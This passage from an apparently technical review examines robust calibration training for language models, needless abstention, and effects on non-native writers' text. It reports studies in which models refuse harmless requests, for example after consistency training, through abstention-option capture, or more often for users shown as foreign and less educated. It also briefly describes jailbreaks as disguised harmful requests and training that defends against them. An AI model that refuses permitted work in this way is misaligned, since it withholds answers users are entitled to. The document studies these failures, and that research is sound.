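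The task term partly counteracts the last term. If the model is right on 95% of such questions, the task term alone is smallest at 95% confidence. Adding the last term, with β set to 1 and the sensitivity held at 0.3, moves the minimum to 91%. The model would then be underconfident by 4 points on clean questions only because its probabilities shift when the wording changes. Training can also reduce the sensitivity itself, which would shrink this effect.

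The consistency term can also make the model underconfident. As written, the formula holds the prediction for the perturbed copy fixed and moves the clean prediction towards it. If the model gives the right answer 95% on clean text and 70% on a misspelt copy, this term pulls the 95% down. Hiremath and Hiremath describe the term as doing the reverse, making the model match its output on the original input. Holding the clean prediction fixed would achieve that and protect confidence on clean text, but it would also teach the model to be too confident when a typo obscures the question.

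One of their examples shows a small cost of this kind. On the question "What is the capital of France?", entropy rises from 0.02 in the ordinary model to 0.14 after their training. If there were only two possible answers, confidence would fall from 99.7% to about 97%. They call the added uncertainty appropriate, but a model that reliably answers this question correctly should not become less confident in its answer.

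Their reported averages show no clean-data cost. Accuracy in the table is on clean test text.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, their method | ECE, ordinary | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 74.2% | 73.1% | 74.8% | 0.142 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| Sentence pairs | 81.1% | 80.3% | 81.6% | 0.109 | 0.056 | 0.041 |
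| Topic classification | 88.3% | 87.1% | 88.7% | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

On perturbed questions, the method raised question-answering accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1%, compared with 69.8% for adversarial training. If these results hold up, the method improves accuracy on noisy text without reducing accuracy on clean text.

The reported results deserve little weight for now. Hiremath and Hiremath name no models or datasets, describe the question-answering data only as a standard benchmark, and give no test sizes or margins of error. If the test had 2,000 questions, an accuracy of 74% would be uncertain by about 2 points either way, far more than the reported gain of 0.6 points. They also don't say whether they measured ECE on clean or perturbed text, or whether the remaining error is overconfidence or underconfidence. Temperature scaling alone achieved most of the improvement in ECE.

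Their results also suggest that whether accuracy falls depends on the settings. Training on adversarial copies alone lowered clean accuracy to 73.9%, slightly below ordinary training, and they report that a large λ reduces accuracy.

The proposed proof that a low score limits the model's error under the worst perturbation has two invalid steps. One replaces the largest change in the predictions with the average change, which is usually smaller. The other subtracts λH where the argument only justifies subtracting a smaller amount. Both make the claimed limit on error too low, so the proof doesn't support the method.

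### Penalties in one direction and in both

A penalty that acts in both directions discourages confidence that is too low as well as confidence that is too high. The squared error, which is smallest at the calibrated confidence, is an example. If a group of answers is right 90% of the time and all of them get confidence c, the average penalty is

$$0.9\,(1-c)^2 + 0.1\,c^2$$

If the penalty counts only confidence in wrong answers, the first part disappears and the penalty is smallest when c is 0 instead of 0.9. A one-directional penalty therefore needs something else to keep confidence up. In Hiremath and Hiremath's loss, the task term does this.

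A developer may have good reason to treat overconfidence as the worse error, for instance in medical advice. Giving more weight to errors on wrong answers does this without removing the upward pressure on confidence. If those errors count three times as much as errors on correct answers, the best confidence for the same group, where 90% of answers are correct, is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The answers are then underconfident by 15 points, but the developer has chosen that gap and can calculate it in advance.

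A sensitivity penalty that acted in both directions would not work as well. Suppose a model has no information about the answer to a yes-or-no question and gives each option 50% however the question is worded. Its sensitivity is 0 and its entropy is 0.69, so a penalty on any difference between the two would push the model towards certainty, though its uncertainty is justified. Sensitivity is only one reason for uncertainty, so the pressure to raise confidence should come from whether the answers are right.

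Jawad and Caragea choose α and β by minimising the Brier score, which penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence, but their multiplier can only lower confidence, so it can't correct underconfidence. DisCal's gate can also only lower confidence. A calibrator that computed a new confidence directly from the original confidence and the stability score could raise it as well.

NOVA's selection of training examples can raise or lower a model's confidence. Among right answers, it favors one given with 90% confidence over one given with 60%, and among wrong answers, it favors 10% over 60%. Its weakness is selecting with hindsight. If 15 of a model's 16 responses are wrong with 80% confidence and one is right with 100% confidence, Liu and colleagues would keep the right one if it passed the other filters. The model would then learn to be completely certain on a question it gets right about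 6% of the time.

Penalising both overconfidence and underconfidence protects clean text only if the training data includes clean text. DisCal's fitting penalises underconfidence only on noisy questions, where the right level of confidence is lower. NOVA's data includes examples that pair a correct passage with harmless ones. These reward confidence in right answers, which is probably the best protection any of these methods offers. The equivalent for typos would be to train on clean, harmlessly misspelt and badly garbled questions together, and to give the calibrator some input that differs between them.

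## Abstaining on harmless noise

Low confidence does more damage when a system acts on it. Many systems withhold low-confidence answers, so someone who types "mcuh" for "much" might get no answer to a question the system could have handled.

A needless abstention is a question that the system would have answered correctly but withheld. For each of N questions, let r be 1 if the answer would have been right and w be 1 if the system withholds it. The rate of needless abstention is

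$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,w_i$$

A does not increase when the model withholds a wrong answer or declines a question that has no answer. The clean-data cost is the increase in A over the matched control on clean or harmlessly noisy text. If training makes the model answer a question incorrectly, that counts as lost accuracy instead, so no question counts twice.

Finding r is easy when a program hides an answer the model has already produced, because researchers can grade the hidden answer. When the model itself replies "I don't know", there is no answer to grade. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) therefore uses two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, and in the second it is told to answer every question it refused. This method counts lucky guesses as needless abstentions. If a model knows nothing about 100 four-option questions and refuses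 them all, about 25 of its forced answers will still be right.

### Withholding answers below a threshold

Suppose a system answers 1,000 clean questions with well-calibrated confidence and shows only answers with confidence of at least 0.80. Robust training then lowers every confidence by 0.05.

| Questions | Right answers | Confidence before | Shown before | Confidence after | Shown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
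| 600 | 570 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 250 | 210 | 0.84 | Yes | 0.79 | No |
| 150 | 90 | 0.60 | No | 0.55 | No |

Coverage falls from 85% to 60%, and users lose 210 correct answers. The system was already withholding 90 correct answers in the bottom row, so A rises from 9% to 30%. Selective accuracy improves from 91.8% to 95%, because 40 of the 250 lost answers were wrong.

A small drop has a large effect because many answers had a confidence just above the threshold. If the middle group had started at 0.86, the system would still have given those answers after the same drop. The calibrator DisCal is especially prone to such jumps because its gate drops sharply if even one of the five sampled answers disagrees. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would withhold every answer with such a disagreement.

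Refitting the threshold fully repairs a uniform drop in confidence. With the threshold at 0.75, the system in the table shows the same 850 answers as before. Which answers a threshold can separate depends only on the order of their confidences, so moving it can undo the effect of any change that preserves the order.

It cannot undo a change that affects only some inputs. Suppose that a fifth of the questions in each group contain a harmless typo, and that training lowers confidence by 0.25 on those questions alone. The average drop is still 0.05, but the order of the questions by confidence has changed.

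| Questions | Right answers | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|
| 480 clean, easy | 456 | 0.95 |
| 200 clean, medium | 168 | 0.84 |
| 120 with typos, easy | 114 | 0.70 |
| 120 clean, hard | 72 | 0.60 |
| 50 with typos, medium | 42 | 0.59 |
| 30 with typos, hard | 18 | 0.35 |

With the threshold at 0.80, the system still answers 85% of the clean questions but none of the 200 with typos. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 lets it answer the easy questions with typos again. To answer the medium ones, it needs a threshold of 0.59, but then it also answers the 120 hard clean questions and gets 48 of them wrong. The developer has to accept either 42 lost correct answers or 48 extra mistakes. A separate, lower threshold for questions with harmless typos would avoid this choice, but it requires a way to detect such questions, like the detectors in the previous section.

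The published evidence on thresholds and typos concerns the opposite error, in which a system gives a wrong answer when it should abstain. Brom chose thresholds on 1,000 clean items to meet a 95% reliability target. Every system met the target on new clean items but missed it on text with a mixture of errors at a 10% rate. This failure is a reason for robust training, but it doesn't show how many right answers a system would withhold after that training.

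Hiremath and Hiremath add an abstention rule to their training method and claim a theoretical guarantee about its selective risk, which is 1 minus selective accuracy. Such a guarantee sets no minimum for coverage, so it doesn't prevent needless abstention either.

### Abstention as a learned reply

A model can also learn to write "I don't know" or to pick an option such as "Cannot be determined", but these replies may not reflect its confidence. A scoring rule can define how confident a model should be before it answers. For example, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and an abstention scores zero, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that open models given a scoring rule did not abstain in line with it.

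A learned habit of abstaining also has no threshold that a developer can refit. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that an Apple on-device language model refused 57 of 310 harmless summarising tasks (18.4%), while the comparison models refused none. Turning on Apple's more permissive setting for such tasks did not change the refusal rate. The model also confidently answered questions based on false premises, so its refusals were a poor guide to when it was likely to be wrong.

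Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, shows how training can create a habit of abstaining. Rath tested small models that had learned from a larger model's responses, a method called distillation. The test was BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". For example, a question might describe an older and a younger person and ask which one is bad with computers. Each of these questions has a second version that adds the missing information, which makes one of the two people the right answer.

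Rath tried to teach abstention to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, by adding refusal examples to a training set of 51,760 ordinary instructions. The examples came in two forms:

- **Letter examples** were ambiguous questions with the letter of the "unknown" option as the target answer. They made up 1%, 2%, 5% or 7% of the training data.
- **Paired examples** put each ambiguous question beside its answerable twin, with the right answer to both, to teach the model when to abstain. They made up 5% of the data.

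The control was trained on the same instructions with human-written answers and no refusal examples. On BBQ, every model trained with refusal examples chose "unknown" for at least 98% of the ambiguous questions, as intended. But on a set of answerable questions, these models named a person at most 13% of the time, compared with 88% for the control.

To test whether the models had lost the ability to answer, Rath gave them 2,376 school science questions with four options each. The models then answered the same questions with a fifth option, "Cannot be determined", which was never correct.

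| Training | Accuracy without the extra option | Accuracy with it | Chose the extra option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 76% | 73% | 14.0% |
| Control | 76% | 76% | 3.2% |
| Letter examples, 1% | 77% | 34% | 63.0% |
| Letter examples, 2% | 68% | 13% | 85.4% |
| Letter examples, 5% | 76% | 15% | 84.8% |
| Letter examples, 7% | 75% | 4% | 95.4% |
| Paired examples, 5% | 75% | 55% | 36.4% |
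| Paired examples, 5%, with distillation | 34% | 1% | 98.6% |

Most of the models still answered as well as the control when they had no way to abstain. Rath calls their behaviour abstention-option capture, meaning that they abstain whenever that option is available. The exception was the model trained with both paired examples and distillation, which lost accuracy even without the option. Distillation explains part of that loss, since a model distilled from the same larger model without refusal examples scored only 64%.

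The table also gives a rough idea of how many abstentions were needless. If the untrained model had abstained at random, it would have lost about 11 points of accuracy (14% of 76). It lost only 3, so it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The model with 7% letter examples lost 71 points, almost exactly the 72 or so it would have lost by abstaining at random (95.4% of 75). Training made the model abstain more often and removed nearly all the connection between abstaining and not knowing the answer.

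Smaller doses had a similar but weaker effect. Rath added 52, 130 or 260 paired examples, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the data, and tested the models on three more question sets. On a harder set of science questions, the models chose the extra option 16%, 25% and 39% of the time, compared with 7% for the untrained model and 6% for the control. They never chose it on a set of common-sense questions, where its letter did not appear in their training examples, so the habit was partly tied to the format. Consistent with this, a 5% dose that mixed letters, free text and shuffled options did not cause capture, but it also failed to preserve the model's original pattern of abstaining on ambiguous questions.

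Capture can also occur without refusal examples. The smaller SmolLM2-360M chose the extra option on 93% of the harder science questions before any training by Rath, and ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 14%. For Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning without refusal examples raised the rate from 3.5% to 20%.

The study is relevant to robust calibration training only by analogy, since it involved no typos and did not test whether the models' confidence was calibrated. Rath also trained only one small model with added refusal examples, mostly with one run per version, and cautions that the findings may not hold for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Still, a model trained to abstain on badly garbled questions could develop the same problem, learning to abstain whenever it has the option or whenever the text contains a typo. A developer could check for these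 habits by testing the model with and without the option, and on questions with harmless typos.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) measures the effect of adding an "Unknown" option without training. Across six combinations of model and true-or-false question set, a 10-point rise in abstention came with a 5.6-point drop in accuracy. This suggests that a little over half of the withheld answers would have been right. Random guessing would get half of them right, so many may have been guesses that a cautious system should withhold. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never chose "Unknown" and accuracy barely changed.

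### Abstention on answerable questions

Direct measurements of abstention on misspelt but answerable questions are hard to find. The closest design is *RefusalBench* (2025), which alters questions and their source passages at low, medium and high intensity. At low intensity, a passage might give a distance as approximately 120 miles and then as exactly 121 miles. Refusing to answer "Is the distance over 100 miles?" would be needless, since both figures are over 100. At high intensity, a passage mentions both a baseball bat and the animal, and refusing a question about the weight of a "bat" is correct. These changes affect meaning instead of spelling, but the same grading would work for typos, with "mcuh" as a low-intensity error and an unreadable quantity as a high-intensity one.

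Even on clean text, abstention rates differ widely between models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice science questions that included the right answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions, Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Some of these abstentions may have been justified, because a model might not know the answer. But replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, so abstention depended much more on the model than on whether the question was answerable. A study that compared a robustly trained model with a different model would mostly measure this variation.

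Simply asking a model to abstain can also produce many refusals. In *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026), an abstention instruction raised refusals on answerable questions from 6.1% to 27.6% and cut answers to unanswerable ones from 53.7% to 25.4%. The instruction changed the kind of error more than the number of errors, which suggests that many of the new refusals replaced wrong answers rather than correct ones.

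A model can abstain more often without giving fewer correct answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tests a method that made reasoning models abstain more often on unanswerable questions. In most settings, accuracy on answerable questions stayed close to the original model's and sometimes rose slightly. None of these results involves typos, so they show that the loss of accuracy can be avoided in a related setting, but not how large it is after robust calibration training.

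### Refusals of harmless requests after consistency training

Consistency training resembles robust calibration training, but it trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the clean one, rather than to fit its confidence. Researchers have used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that hide a harmful request inside a story or other disguise. In these studies, models refuse requests that they treat as harmful. Such refusals reveal little about calibration, because a model can be certain of an answer and still refuse to give it. They are useful here because they show what happens to harmless inputs when training targets altered ones.

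*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of consistency training, using requests that a model refused when plain but answered when disguised. Output training teaches the model to give its original refusal to the disguised prompt. Activation training makes the model's internal state on the disguised prompt resemble its state on the plain one. The table shows how often each model answered 105 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, and how often disguised harmful requests succeeded on a separate test.

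| Model | Harmless answered, original | After output training | After activation training | Attack success, original | After output training | After activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.3% | 90.5% | 95.2% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.1% | 92.4% | 100% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
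| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

Output training made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts. The Gemma models' scores dropped by 3 to 8 points, or roughly three to eight prompts each, so chance could explain the smaller drops. Activation training caused few extra refusals but gave much weaker protection, especially for the three newest models.

These figures probably overstate the cost for ordinary users, because every harmless prompt in the test was designed to look harmful. Irpan and colleagues also trained only on refusals. Developers usually add harmless prompts with helpful answers, which the researchers expect would reduce the problem. The comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the disguises from the effect of training on refusals. The measurements are also uncertain because another model judged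 which responses were refusals, and the researchers agreed with 79% of its judgments in the 104 difficult cases they checked by hand.

The results depend on which behaviour the training copies. Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training to stop models agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In that case the models copied ordinary answers, and output training changed accuracy on unaltered questions by less than 2 points for all five models. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model to copy calm replies to repeated criticism. This made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%.

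Ordinary output training uses a fixed set of responses written in advance. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write its own response to the altered prompt at each training step, and a frozen copy of the original model scores every token as if it had seen the clean prompt. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the two methods gave about equal resistance to jailbreaks, but ordinary training caused many more refusals of harmless requests and reduced accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. Refusals may explain part of that drop, since a refused question scores nothing.

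The newer method did not fully solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues trained three models to mention relevant safety facts, such as the danger of giving whole cherry tomatoes to small children, and tested them on harmless questions about the same subjects. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on a 0-to-1 scale. They attribute the drop to refusals concentrated on a few facts. The other two models scored at least as well as before.

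*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for why models refuse harmless requests. Harmful training prompts also contain harmless cues, and the model learns to associate those cues with refusing. Even with general harmless text added to the training data, the model can still refuse many harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Similarly, a model trained to abstain on garbled questions might associate any misspelling with abstaining, and adding only clean questions might not correct this.

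A more targeted remedy is to train on harmless prompts that look like attacks. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples four responses to each such prompt and, if at least one is not a refusal, keeps the prompt with that response as the training target. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts survived the filter. If the refusals had been spread evenly across prompts, the filter would have discarded only about 0.1% of them. The model must therefore have refused about 9% of the prompts all four times, and the filter discarded those. A developer who adapts this method to typos should add correct answers from another source for the harmless misspelt questions on which the model always abstains, since it most needs training on those.

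## Effects on text from non-native writers

Most of the noise in the experiments so far consists of random typos. People who write in a second language tend to repeat other kinds of errors, such as dropping articles, putting the wrong ending on a verb, choosing a word that no native speaker would use, or setting out a request in an unfamiliar order. Non-native writing is a hard test for robust calibration training because a model trained on random typos rarely meets these patterns, and robust training also tends to neglect rare examples. About two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020, *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*).

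Nobody appears to have measured a model's confidence on text from non-native writers before and after robust calibration training. The available evidence concerns accuracy, answer quality and refusals.

### How learners' errors differ from random typos

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, compared how several kinds of error in the instruction affect machine translation. They put errors into four instructions that ask a model to translate a sentence, and left the sentence itself intact. Six models translated 500 passages in each of three language pairs. For each kind of error, the researchers calculated the correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original. A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the instruction moved further from standard English,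 and one near 0 means that the change hardly mattered.

| Kind of error | Example, from "Translate this from" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random character changes | "Reaajaky fgo trormm" (an extreme case) | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | "Tranzlate thees from" | 0.75 |
| Common misspellings | "Trranslate ti from" | 0.49 |
| Learners' phrasing with misspellings | | 0.44 |
| Learners' phrasing alone | "Make this text in" | 0.18 |

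One of the four instructions seemed to work better in learners' phrasing. Lower scores did not always mean worse translations, because the model had often added text around the translation that a person could ignore, such as an explanation or a copy of the instruction. The choice of instruction affected quality more than most realistic errors did.

These results suggest how robust calibration training could go wrong. A calibrator trained on random typos might learn to lower its confidence as text moves away from standard English. That would be roughly right for the top row of the table but wrong for the bottom row, where unusual phrasing barely affected quality. Someone learning English would then get an equally good answer with lower confidence. The calibrator DisCal is partly protected from this mistake because it does not receive the text itself, but a model fine-tuned on damaged questions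 does read the text and could learn it.

This is an inference from one task with artificial errors. The correlations also show how consistently quality fell and not by how much.

### Answer quality and accuracy

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied a wider range of learner-like writing. Their dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts, which they built in four steps:

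1. They collected real first messages that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, and kept those about writing tasks, such as editing a text, drafting an email or writing fiction.
2. One model translated each message into good English as a reference.
3. Another model translated the same message at prescribed levels of fluency, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), on five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (grammar and sentence construction) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters).
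4. They filtered out faulty translations.

At the lowest level, one prompt begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". Thirty-four open models answered the same random sample of 5,000 prompts, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the reference version of the request.

Prompts one level higher in a single dimension got answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in quality. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The regression adds the effects of the dimensions, so answers to a prompt one level lower in all four would score roughly 0.26 to 0.46 points lower, a bigger difference than a tenfold increase in model size made. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens left out organisation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions.

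The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But in a separate analysis of three models, prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same respects. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the quality gap than higher-level features do. Their estimates only partly support this, since mechanics was one of the two dimensions with the largest effects on quality. When they compared paired requests with similar meanings, again on three models, better mechanics still went with better answers, while better grammar went with slightly worse ones. Spelling therefore looks like a sensible target for robust training, and grammar less important.

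Some of the loss may have nothing to do with English. At the lowest level of content, the translating model had to produce vague or off-topic ideas, and a vague request is harder to fulfil in any language. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so the translations lost some information. The judge also scored answers against the reference request instead of the one the model received, which penalises faithful answers to garbled requests.

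The study has other limits. No learner wrote any of the prompts, and Chinese is the only first language represented. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with human scores (a rank correlation of 0.55), and the judge was one of the 34 models it graded. The researchers did not measure confidence, so their results can indicate where doubt might be justified, but not whether a model expresses it.

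Prompts from real people produced smaller differences. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) gave 124 people a task and the desired output, and asked them to write the prompt. The participants wrote 12,519 prompts for about a thousand items in ten tasks, and the researchers recorded each writer's first language. The table shows the accuracy of five models on the classification tasks. The objective tasks have a single right answer, and the only subjective one is predicting the rating that goes with a food review.

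| Model | Objective, native | Objective, non-native | Subjective, native | Subjective, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet | 87% | 87% | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 75% | 79% |

On the objective tasks, the gap never exceeded one point. When the researchers instead compared native speakers from Western countries with everyone else, the largest gap was two points, for GPT-4o. On the food reviews, all five models did better with non-native writers. The models tended to rate native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writer intended. About 60% of GPT-4o's errors on native speakers' reviews were in that direction, compared with 50% on non-native speakers' reviews.

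The gaps may be small partly because of who took part. Participants needed English at the level of a high-school or university degree, and the researchers discarded prompts from people who had misunderstood the task. FABLE includes much weaker writing. The published version of the study, by Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2025), reports that open-ended writing tasks were largely unaffected by whether the writer was a native speaker. This also differs from the FABLE results, but Reusens and colleagues measured how closely each answer resembled the model's own answer to the original prompt, while the FABLE judge rated quality.

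### Refusals for users who seem less fluent

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the person asking before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about school science or common misconceptions, without rewording the questions. One biography describes a neuroscientist from Boston. Another, written in broken English, describes a man with little schooling from a small Russian village. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model refused to answer.

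| Biography | Claude Opus (2024) | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Only Claude refused more often, and only for users who were both foreign and less educated. Its accuracy on the science questions also fell most for these users, from 95.6% with no biography to 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. It was 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian and 91.7% for a less educated American. All three models also lost accuracy on the misconception questions when the biography described a non-native speaker.

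The questions were identical, so they were no harder to understand. Without a biography, Claude answered 96% of the science questions and 78% of the misconception questions correctly, so most of the additional refusals probably replaced correct answers. In one refusal, it told the user that the terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. This is a clear case of needless abstention, though it came from the model's response to a stereotype rather than from training on noisy text.

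The biographies combine learner-like English with details about a user's background, so the results don't show how much each contributes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. Users rarely introduce themselves this way, but a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could give the model similar information.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models. The conference version by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) reports the same pattern. The nearest later evidence is *HealMed* (2026), which counted explicit refusals of open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, and most often in Zulu (2%) and Swahili (1.5%). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. These rates are encouraging, but the test did not describe the user or include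 learners' English, so it does not show whether the earlier problem remains.

### Warranted and unwarranted doubt

Lower confidence on non-native text is justified when the model is also less accurate on it. If a model gets 90% of questions right in standard English and 75% in learners' English, its confidence should fall by 15 points. If its accuracy stays at 90%, the same drop in confidence is unwarranted.

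Comparisons between languages have found both too little confidence and too much. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the reading difficulty of encyclopedia articles for children. It was more accurate on French articles than on English ones (94.7% against 88.7%) but less confident on average (7.6 against 8.0, on a scale from 1 to 9). *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English, so it expressed too little doubt in Mandarin. Neither study covers English written by learners, but together they show that low confidence on unfamiliar text needs to be checked against accuracy.

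A matched-pair test can do this for robust calibration training:

1. Collect questions with known answers, each in a standard version and a non-native version with the same meaning.
2. Run the robustly trained system and its matched control on both versions. Record each answer, its confidence and any abstention. If the system abstains, ask it again for an answer so that it can be graded.
3. Keep the pairs in which both versions got the right answer.
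4. Within those pairs, compare confidence and abstention between the two versions. The increase in the difference over the control is the apparent cost of the training.

The following table gives invented results for a robustly trained system on 100 pairs.

| Result | Pairs | Confidence, standard | Confidence, non-native | Withheld, standard | Withheld, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 4 | 36 |
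| Right in standard only | 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| Right in non-native only | 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong in both | 6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 6 | 6 |

In the 80 pairs in the top row, confidence is 18 points lower for the non-native version, and the system withholds 36 right answers, compared with 4 for the other version. If the control's confidence were also lower for the non-native version of the same pairs, but by only 4 points, the training would account for the other 14 points.

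Selecting pairs that are right in both versions has a drawback, because a right answer can be lucky. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each standard question correctly and a 70% chance on each non-native version, and reports exactly those confidences. Among the pairs it gets right both times, confidence is still 25 points lower for the non-native version, though the doubt is fully warranted. One remedy is to sample several answers to each version and keep only the pairs that the model gets right every time. Another is to check the whole set of pairs as well, using

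$$U = (\bar c_s - \bar c_n) - (a_s - a_n)$$

Here the c's are average confidences, the a's are accuracies, and s and n stand for the standard and non-native versions. U is the fall in confidence that the fall in accuracy does not explain, and it is 0 for the lucky model. In the table, average confidence falls from 84.9% to 67.5% and accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, so U is 17.4 − 6 = 11.4 points. The signed gap on the non-native versions is −16.5 points, so the system is underconfident there and has not merely lost some earlier overconfidence.

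Parts of the test already exist. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports, for each language, the share of Llama 3's correct answers given with low confidence. The data from Reusens and colleagues could supply the pairs, since it has about 12 prompts per item from different writers and the objective tasks have known answers. The remaining step is to run a robustly trained system and its control on these prompts and record their confidence.

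### Fine-tuning on learners' inflection errors

Tan and colleagues made an early attempt to train models on errors typical of learners. They focused on inflections, the word endings and forms that mark tense or number, because second-language speakers often get them wrong. Their program, MORPHEUS, replaces each noun, verb and adjective in a sentence with the form that most increases the model's error. It turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A model that had answered "2018" then replied that there was no answer.

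Researchers tested two versions of SpanBERT, a small model that finds answers in a passage. One had trained only on answerable questions, and the other had also trained on unanswerable ones, so it could reply "no answer". Both were scored on the same answerable questions by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. When MORPHEUS introduced grammatical errors into the questions, the first version's score fell from 91.9 to 82.9 and the second's from 88.5 to 69.5. Learning to abstain had made the model much more fragile to these errors.

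To make the second version more robust, Tan and colleagues counted how often each inflection had caused a failure, then inserted inflections at random into the training text at those frequencies. They made four altered copies of each clean example, so 80% of the training set was noisy, and fine-tuned the model for up to four epochs (passes through the data). The table gives F1 scores. Scores in the attacked columns come from a fresh MORPHEUS attack on each model, and the last column gives the result of the break-even formula.

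| Questions | Epochs | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 11% |
| Answerable | 4 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 69.5 | 82.9 | 15% |
| All | 1 | 87.7 | 86.0 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 16% |
| All | 4 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 84.7 | 5% |

The paper's abstract describes a significant gain in robustness "without sacrificing performance on clean data". This is close to true across all questions after four epochs, when the score was 0.6 points lower. It is less true for answerable questions, where the score was 1.7 points lower after one epoch and 2.4 after four. Since further training lowered the score on answerable questions but raised it overall, the improvement must have come from the unanswerable ones. The model may have become more likely to reply "no answer", which would help on those questions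 and hurt on the rest.

The loss was larger for translation. After one epoch, a translation model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8 on clean text and rose from 20.6 to 31.4 under attack.

The comparison has no matched control, so some of the loss may come from further training of any kind.

Results under the attack also overstate the benefit for real learners, who do not choose the endings that most confuse a model. With inflections picked at random instead, the untrained SpanBERT scored 84.9 on answerable questions, only 3.6 points below its clean score. If one epoch of training raised its score on randomly inflected questions to 86.8, the same as the trained model's score on clean ones, the gain would be 1.9 points, against a loss of 1.7 on clean questions. Training would then raise the average score only if nearly half of all questions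 contained such errors.

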